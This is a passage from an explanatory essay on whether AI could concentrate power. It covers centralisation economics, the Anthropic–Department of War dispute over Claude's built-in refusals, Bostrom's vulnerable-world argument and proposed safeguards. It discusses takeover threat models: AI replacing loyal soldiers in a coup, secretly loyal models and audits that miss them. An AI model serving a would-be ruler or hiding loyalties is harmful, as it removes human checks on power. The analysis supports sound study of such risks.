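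AI could weaken people's bargaining position more than oil does. Oil revenue pays soldiers and police officers, but the ruler must still keep them loyal. AI might both bring in revenue and replace them. However, an oil state can sell nearly all its oil abroad, while AI companies sell mostly to businesses and people at home and in other democracies, who could stop buying. That leverage would last only as long as those customers had their own incomes.

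### Whether a centre could know enough to rule

A central ruler with loyal staff would still face another old problem, ignorance. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the knowledge needed is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers will pay late, and a haulier knows which lorry will come back half empty. Much of this knowledge changes daily or is hard to put into words. Prices let people act on it without sending it to anyone.

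Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens both halves of this argument. It can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, for example by learning from recordings of skilled workers. It can also process far more information than any group of managers can.

They illustrate this with a chain of cafés. If only the local manager can know what the neighbourhood likes to eat, it is better for her to own the ovens too. Owning them gives her a stronger reason to learn local tastes, because she can still profit from what she learns if she falls out with the chain. Once headquarters can acquire the same knowledge, it may be better for the chain to own the ovens, because the benefits of coordinating all the cafés can outweigh the manager's loss of motivation.

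Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can process information about *K* of them. Let *λ* (lambda) be how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and *α* (alpha) the fraction of its uncoordinated value that a manager could obtain alone. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, central ownership is certain to produce more if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

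Suppose there are 100 cafés and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only ten cafés, coordination must make effort about 12 times as valuable to favour central control. The threshold falls to 2.4 times if headquarters can handle fifty, and to 1.2 times if it can handle all of them. A better computer at headquarters can therefore favour central control even if coordination is no more useful than before.

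The change is somewhat larger in the model than it would be in practice, because the model allows only complete central ownership or complete local ownership. A real chain that could run only ten of its hundred cafés centrally might do that and leave the other ninety to their managers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe conditions under which decentralisation still wins:

- Some knowledge stays local. People may continue to be better at reading a customer's face, or at handling rare cases on which there is little data.
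- Some decisions cannot wait for a distant centre. A rover on Mars has to avoid a rock by itself, because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive.
- No contract or plan covers every situation, so even AI systems may need authority to act when something unexpected happens.
- Laws and preferences can keep decisions apart. Competition authorities can block mergers, and people may insist on a human judge even if a machine would be more consistent.

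AI can also move knowledge away from the centre. If it gives a single café the purchasing skills of a large chain, the café may no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility but expect central control to prevail where decisions depend heavily on one another. They forecast that exceptions like the café will make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. These examples show that information technology can accompany centralisation, but much else changed over the same period, including trade and competition policy. They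 leave it to later research to test whether companies that adopt AI centralise their decisions.

Several competing chains are still several centres of power, even if each has a powerful headquarters. Central planning of a whole economy would remove that competition, and with it the prices and experiments that show what people want. A planner cannot learn from past data whether customers would have liked a product that nobody has tried to sell.

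A ruler who only wants to stay in power needs to know less than an economic planner does, because he mainly needs to know who might oppose him. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff, and even more informants, to watch a population of 16 million. AI that could read messages and combine records might let a much smaller staff do the same work.

### Rivals, open models and slow adoption

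The AI industry has so far been competitive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, counted 17 changes in the lead among the most advanced models between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, have followed a few months behind. A company that tried to dominate others with its best model would therefore face rivals with systems nearly as good.

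But a handful of companies can keep overtaking one another and still be an oligarchy. Open models also give people capable AI without the computers to run millions of copies of it. And a lag of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If AI research sped up tenfold and the lag stayed at three months, the followers would be behind by two and a half years of progress at the present rate. Forethought expects something like this once AI can do AI research better than people can. The followers might speed up too, which would shrink the lag, so the outcome depends on whether the leader can keep its methods secret and obtain more computing power.

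Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any such advantage would transform society quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took about forty years to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods. They expect AI to take decades to spread too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and think many jobs will become mostly about supervising it. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers would itself concentrate power.

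Slow adoption gives courts, voters and unions time to respond. It offers less protection if rulers automate a few important institutions first, because a government can control a country without automating jobs like hairdressing and building. The US military adopted AI quickly. It started using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in March 2025, according to a company court filing reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. By February 2026, it was using Claude widely for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. However, these uses help soldiers and analysts, and are still far from replacing an army.

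Many powerful people would also lose from a takeover. A billionaire could lose his property, a general his command and a foreign government its independence. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have reason to support protection against coups as long as they don't know who would win one. But as in Weingast's model of citizens facing a ruler, each would need to expect the others to resist before resisting.

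### Chips, data centres and capital

AI hardware is more concentrated than the market for models. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch could identify, and China about 15%.

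Competing at the frontier also takes enormous capital. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 stock market listing, which Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports as the most any company has raised in one. Few newcomers could raise as much, so the number of leading developers is more likely to fall than to grow unless AI becomes much cheaper to train.

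No company or country controls every stage of this supply chain, however, and the Dutch or Taiwanese government could stop exports to a regime that seized power elsewhere. That would hurt a ruler who needed new chips but would not disable the chips he already had. He could also threaten or buy off a few suppliers more easily than a million soldiers.

Current competition between developers protects better against a takeover by one company than by a head of state, because a head of state has legal authority over every company in the country. The evidence for this competition comes from the last few years, whereas the fear that a single project will dominate is a forecast for when AI can improve itself.

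### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. The company had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

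Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that AI could combine scattered records, many of which the government can legally buy without a warrant, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought current AI was too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained troops. This objection was mainly about reliability, but troops' judgement also includes the ability to refuse orders.

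He said the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop the restrictions. He called the last two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

On 27 February, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that they would exclude Anthropic. The government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of War relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

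In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that it did not apply to a company openly enforcing its contract terms. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech because it acted out of a "desire to make a public example" of the company (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

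The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law behind that designation covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy.

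The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to it, since the court has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

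The department's supporters see a private company trying to overrule an elected government. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, welcomed the September ruling because it would keep companies' opinions out of the chain of command. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that an army cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. He also agrees with Judge Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review.

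Anthropic's supporters think the government is punishing the company for declining to sell something. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that contractors must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a security threat. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage.

Each camp has identified a real form of unchecked power. If Anthropic could decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, voters would have no way to remove the people responsible. But the department's demand for all lawful uses protects people only as far as the law does, and somebody still has to judge whether an order is lawful. Soldiers can each make that judgement themselves, whereas with AI it depends on how the developer trained the model and on what the government's lawyers say. The September ruling makes it riskier for a developer to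 build in refusals that the government dislikes.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions and says it lost billions of dollars in business. The government could still look elsewhere, and the department said it would contract only with companies that accepted any lawful use. If four companies could each supply the technology, and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refused would be 41%. Competition between developers makes it harder for one of them to dominate a government, but easier for the government to find one that will cooperate.

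The developers still depend on their staff, however. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers need them to build the next models, so their objections carry some weight as long as AI cannot do that work.

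## Designs for a decentralised future and whether they could be adopted

People who want power to stay dispersed have proposed checks that do not depend on AI developers needing their staff. Some of these are for AI and some for society in general. Four tests help to compare them:

- Agency: does the design leave people real decisions, or does it only look after them?
- Safety: can it stop a catastrophe that a single person, company or state could cause?
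- Durability: can it withstand the people it restrains?
- Adoption: can existing authorities put it in place in time?

The tests often conflict, since an authority strong enough to stop a reckless state may also be strong enough to rule everyone else. A design that fails one test can still be worth having if another design compensates for that failure.

### Why dispersed power could be fatal

The most serious objection to dispersing power is that some future technology might let almost anyone destroy a great deal. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

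He imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and he regards this as luck. His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

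- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

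Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual. One in a million is about 8,200 people worldwide. If each could destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, 82 cities would still be lost. The threat of prison would not deter these people, because they do not care what happens to them.

Other black balls could cause disaster without anyone so extreme. One might make it safe for either of two hostile states to strike first and dangerous to wait. Another might let millions of people each gain a little from something that is ruinous when half the world does it. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% of income could tempt that many.

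He considers two remedies. One is preventive policing. In its most intense form, everyone would have to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI would analyse the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost about 0.9% of projected world output for 2026. The other is global governance strong enough to ban a weapon everywhere, which could come from an international body or from one dominant superpower. Some dangers would require both, because a deadly pandemic could start in a single state that refused to watch its citizens.

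Waiting for the danger to appear may not work either, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction at any time. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on. To reduce that danger, he suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies must agree before it operates.

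Critics usually reply that such a centre is itself a danger. He accepts much of this objection, as he did for the singleton, because extremists who captured a world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Suppose a dispersed world faces a 0.5% risk of devastation each year, or about 39% over a century. A central authority cuts this to 0.1% a year but also has a 0.5% yearly chance of falling to a tyrant whom nobody can remove. The chance of one disaster or the other over a century is then about 45%. If both are equally bad, the authority is worth having only if its yearly chance of capture is smaller than the yearly risk it removes. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than tyranny would accept a higher chance of capture.

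Nobody knows either number, and Bostrom makes no overall judgement. He says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument best supports central control of a few dangerous things. For example, a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a machine to make it. People would still control their schools, budgets and jobs. This works if the dangerous ingredients are scarce, but not if they are as common as glass.

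### Shared resources without a ruler

Many shared problems need no central ruler. Elinor Ostrom, an American political economist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied people who jointly use fisheries, forests, pastures and canals. She found communities that had sustained these resources for centuries without a government or private owner in charge, as well as many that had failed. Many economists had expected that, without such control, each user would take too much until the resource was ruined.

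Ostrom, in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), describes a laboratory version of the problem. Eight people could each invest tokens privately at a fixed return, or in a shared resource that paid less per token as the total rose. The formula 18*X* − *X*²/4, where *X* is the number of tokens in the shared resource, reproduces her figures for the group's extra gain. The gain peaks at 324 when *X* is 36. One more token would then earn its owner nearly 8 units and reduce the other seven people's combined return by nearly 8. Selfish players should therefore keep adding tokens until *X* reaches 64, where the gain is only 128.

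Without communication, people invested even more than that. They did far better when they could talk face to face, although nobody could enforce their promises. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best and earned 90% of the maximum. In a related experiment in Colombia, villagers who could talk to one another took less from an imaginary forest than villagers who faced a rule imposed from outside with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection.

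Ostrom found no specific rules that worked everywhere, but the lasting arrangements had eight broader features in common:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
- Most of the people affected can help to change the rules.
- Users, or monitors who answer to them, watch the resource and one another.
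- Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- If the resource is part of a larger system, local bodies belong to larger ones, which she calls "nested enterprises".

This is one form of polycentric governance, in which many overlapping decision-making bodies act under shared rules. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. Ostrom, citing an earlier version of the review, says two-thirds of the studies confirm the principles. She thinks some of the others interpret them too rigidly. Case studies cannot fully separate cause from effect, since people may monitor a forest because it is already in good condition.

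Comparisons with government management also favour local users. Among 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those run by farmers tended to produce more rice, share water more equally and be in better repair than those run by government agencies. Among 163 forests in several countries, those that governments had legally protected were no denser than the rest.

Polycentric governance passes the agency test easily, because the people who live with the rules also write them. It does badly on safety. A low penalty for a first offence suits a farmer who takes too much water, but is useless against someone who releases a virus. The arrangements can last for centuries if the state respects them, but the state can abolish them. Adoption is slow because users usually work out their rules by trial and error.

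Late in her career, Ostrom argued that cities, regions and countries should cut carbon emissions in parallel without waiting for a global treaty. That works for climate change because every cut does some good. By contrast, a ban on making a deadly virus may achieve very little if only half the world's laboratories obey it.

### Protection that needs no controller

In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" as a way to prevent catastrophes without putting a ruler in charge. The name is usually short for defensive or decentralised accelerationism. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially those that work without a central controller. His examples include air filters, tests that detect viruses in waste water, and software that can be mathematically proven secure.

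Cleaner indoor air and vaccines can stop an outbreak of an engineered virus without anyone having to identify the attacker in advance or put people's homes under surveillance. Suppose each infected person infects three others. Cleaner air that prevents half of those infections lowers the number to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows. A vaccine that prevents half of the rest lowers it to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out.

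Good defences also make it harder to conquer people. Buterin points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped its self-governing cantons hold off larger neighbours. In Hirshleifer's model of anarchy, strong defences would make fighting less decisive, which helps rivals survive side by side.

But some attacks may have no good defence. Bostrom thinks this could be true of nuclear weapons, though he recommends better air filtration and disease monitoring as partial protection against outbreaks. Many tools also help attackers as well as defenders. For example, a program that finds security flaws is as useful to a hacker as to a bank. And people would benefit from clean air in every school and train whether or not they paid for it, so few would pay voluntarily.

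In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), Buterin accepted that defence might be too slow against superintelligent AI. As a last resort, he proposed a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The approval would apply to every chip or to none, so the bodies could not favour one country. They would still be a central authority, although a very narrow one.

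Defensive technology leaves people free to make their own decisions, and a filter, for example, keeps working whoever is in government. Authorities can buy much of this technology now without new treaties. It protects people only partially, because it has to exist before the attack and cover the method the attacker chooses.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot to hear from experts, discuss an issue and recommend what society should do. Choosing by lot makes it hard for a minority to take over. If 40% of the population supports a party, its supporters have only about a 2% chance of getting a majority of 99 seats. That chance rises if they are more likely than others to accept the invitation.

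In 2016 Ireland set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge, whose first topic was the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted recommended allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then considered the issue, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. Parliament legalised abortion that December.

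France's experience was very different. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on "without filter" the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens. The convention produced 149 proposals in 2020. He rejected three straight away, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and his government dropped or weakened many others. At the convention's last session, members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

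Ireland needed a referendum to change its constitution, so voters made the final decision. The French convention's proposals could go to voters only if Macron called a referendum. To restrain a government that dislikes its advice, an assembly therefore needs a legal right to an answer or a public vote. Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. It chooses topics for assemblies, and the regional parliament has to debate their recommendations.

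Citizens' assemblies are easy to adopt and give their members some agency, but most people never take part in one. They are also far too slow to stop a catastrophe.

### Decentralisation within limits

In *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Alex Chalmers is sceptical of some activists' proposal that the communities affected by AI should own the computers and build small models for particular tasks. Chalmers asks who would count as a member of each community, and how it would keep the activists and professionals who turn up to meetings from taking control. Somebody would also have to pay for the computers, set common standards and settle disputes, which scattered communities cannot easily do by voluntary agreement. And small models may never produce benefits like those of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures.

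His alternative is a society with many overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the whole of anyone's life. He takes this idea from Ostrom and from Alexis de Tocqueville, who admired the clubs, churches and associations of nineteenth-century America. In a blog post recommending the essay, Belshaw summarises the proposal as "bounded decentralisation" with constitutional guardrails.

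Chalmers argues that the people who use a technology should govern its use, because they learn what works by using it. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify clinics that rely on unsafe AI, an insurer could charge those clinics more, and a hospital's buyers could reject a product that does not meet their profession's standards. Higher authorities would handle only what local ones cannot, such as protecting the most powerful models from theft. Farmers in eastern Spain have a similar arrangement for water. Local associations share out each canal's water, and disputes go to a tribunal that has met outside Valencia Cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries.

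This design could start quickly because most of the institutions already exist. It also leaves people several authorities to appeal to. But professions have their own interests. One reader of the essay objected that taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars may call them unsafe in order to keep their jobs.

A larger weakness is that a hospital can refuse to buy a model but cannot stop a company from building one. Chalmers concedes that no number of such institutions would break up concentration among the leading AI developers. The institutions also lose influence if developers stop needing their members as customers. Leicht is more pessimistic in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, arguing that current incentives push towards AI systems incompatible with decentralisation.

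### Safeguards for powerful AI

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argues that a few private firms are writing a new AI-driven constitution without citizens' input, and that the people who live under it have "no exit and no voice". That overstates the position of a chatbot user who can switch to a competitor, but it describes someone whose employer or welfare office uses AI that they cannot refuse. Several proposals would give people outside these firms some control over the most powerful systems.

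The simplest design is to share access. When a model is too dangerous to release widely, 80,000 Hours suggests letting several trusted bodies use it, such as Congress and auditors. A parliamentary committee with the same AI as the president's staff could search a budget for hidden spending as quickly as the staff could hide it. Building data centres in democracies outside the United States would also spread the ability to run advanced models. But access is weaker than control, because a company that hosts everyone's AI can cut off a critic. If the model is secretly loyal to someone, sharing it exposes more users to that person's influence. Each additional user could also misuse the model, which brings back the danger of a vulnerable world.

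Another proposal is to require more than one party's approval before AI takes a major action, such as changing the instructions of a military system. If three independent officials each have a 10% chance of approving an abuse, all three will approve it only 0.1% of the time. However, if each also has a 10% chance of rejecting a legitimate action, it will be blocked 27% of the time. If only two of the three must approve, each error has a 2.8% chance of happening. The safeguard fails if one person can dismiss all three officials.

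Requiring approval from several parties can be very effective for the uses it covers. Its main drawback is delay, which will tempt a leader to bypass the requirement in an emergency. A technical lock that needs several keys is harder to evade than a written rule, provided the leader cannot use another system instead.

Developers could also train AI to obey the law and not just whoever is giving the orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for tell them to. This would prevent a would-be dictator from replacing unwilling soldiers with obedient machines.

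The law is an imperfect guide, however, because it is often vague and a court may take months to decide a question that an AI system has to answer in a second. A ruler who controls parliament can also change the law first, as China's leaders did when they removed the presidential term limit. Law-following AI therefore protects better against a sudden coup than against a government that captures the legislature and the courts. It also depends on training methods that nobody has yet shown to be reliable under serious pressure.

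Independent auditors could test whether an AI system follows the law and look for hidden loyalties. 80,000 Hours also recommends tighter security inside AI companies, so that nobody can tamper with a model unnoticed, and protection for employees who report wrongdoing. These measures are relatively hard for someone seeking power to misuse. But auditors can miss a well-hidden loyalty, and finding one achieves little unless somebody acts on it. In Olken's Indonesian experiment, most of the theft from road projects continued even when officials knew auditors would come.

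Safeguards can also increase the risk of a power grab. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies might prevent a takeover by a company but make one by officials easier. Publicity about the danger could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or start a scramble in which each side tries to do so first.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) combine many such measures in one framework. They think some AI systems already act as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They claim only that AI now makes decisions that institutions used to make, not that it is conscious or a legal person. For example, an automated system wrongly flagged about 200,000 British benefit claims as possible fraud, and claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result.

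Their framework tracks how power shifts among the four actors in five areas: the economy, knowledge, public narratives, legal authority and physical force. Some checks are local: communities could veto an AI system after an assessment of its effects, and permission for AI to make certain decisions would expire unless renewed. Central checks include public computing facilities, an oversight body that can demand documents, and a ban on AI decisions in areas like criminal sentencing. They want governments to monitor the balance of power and step in when it passes agreed thresholds, but they do not say what most of those thresholds should be.

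Treating AI as a fourth actor is useful when nobody in an institution can explain or reverse what a system does, but misleading when a company can retrain the system at will, because the AI is then an extension of the company. Madison's officials could check one another because each had his own will and interests. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recognise that AI's authority comes entirely from the people and institutions that use it, and they leave open who should be liable when it does harm. Their checks would still make sense without a fourth actor if they were aimed at the people who control the AI. The checks also depend on a liberal democracy that already works, so they offer little help in a country whose government has captured its courts.

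### Laws and promises by late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, to document how they made them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models, ordering developers to withdraw them from the European market, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

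These powers are harder to escape than a promise, because companies want European customers and no single member state controls the Commission. But the act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which includes the systems a head of state would be most likely to use in a coup. It also gives ordinary people little direct say in what developers build.

Several American states have passed their own AI laws. California's, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has adopted a law on audits, which could let outsiders check whether a developer's own account is true. Its effect will depend on whether the auditors are independent of the companies and whether the state acts on their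 findings. These state laws may be overturned, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

At the national level, the United States has relied on a promise that no court can enforce. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". An overseer who answers to the president may restrain the companies but is unlikely to restrain the president.

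Global governance has hardly begun. In September the United States announced that it would set up a channel with China for AI incidents and hold regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help them avoid misunderstandings, but it falls far short of the authority that Bostrom thinks some technologies would require.

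None of these measures requires several parties to approve a government's dangerous uses of AI, or gives a legislature the same AI as the executive. Authorities have so far found it easier to demand information from companies than to limit themselves. They have also been slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. A democracy can move faster after a shock, but its leaders can also gain emergency powers most easily then.

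The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence above, because nobody has tested most of these designs against a determined attempt to seize power.

| Design | Agency | Safety | Durability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide surveillance and global governance | Weak | Strong unless a tyrant captures it | Strong, even in a tyrant's hands | Unlikely before a disaster |
| Polycentric governance | Strong | Weak | Strong where the state respects it | Slow |
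| Defensive technology | Strong | Partial | Strong once installed | Possible now if someone pays |
| Citizens' assemblies | Partial | Weak | Weak without a legal role | Easy |
| Bounded decentralisation | Strong | Partial | Partial, while developers need customers | Mostly possible now |
| Shared access to AI | Partial | Mixed, as misuse may rise | Weak if one company hosts it | Possible by contract or law |
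| Approval by several parties | Partial | Strong for the uses it covers | Depends on independent approvers | Possible, but leaders may resist |
| Law-following AI | Partial | Partial | Weak if a ruler can change the law | Needs more reliable training |
| Independent audits | Weak | Partial | Depends on someone acting on the results | Has begun |
| AI treated as a fourth actor | Strong if communities get a veto | Partial | Untested | Slow |
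| EU powers over general-purpose AI | Weak | Partial, with military uses exempt | Fairly strong against companies | In force |
| American state laws | Weak | Partial | Open to federal challenge | Adopted in several states |
| White House accord | Weak | Weak | Weak | Signed, but voluntary |
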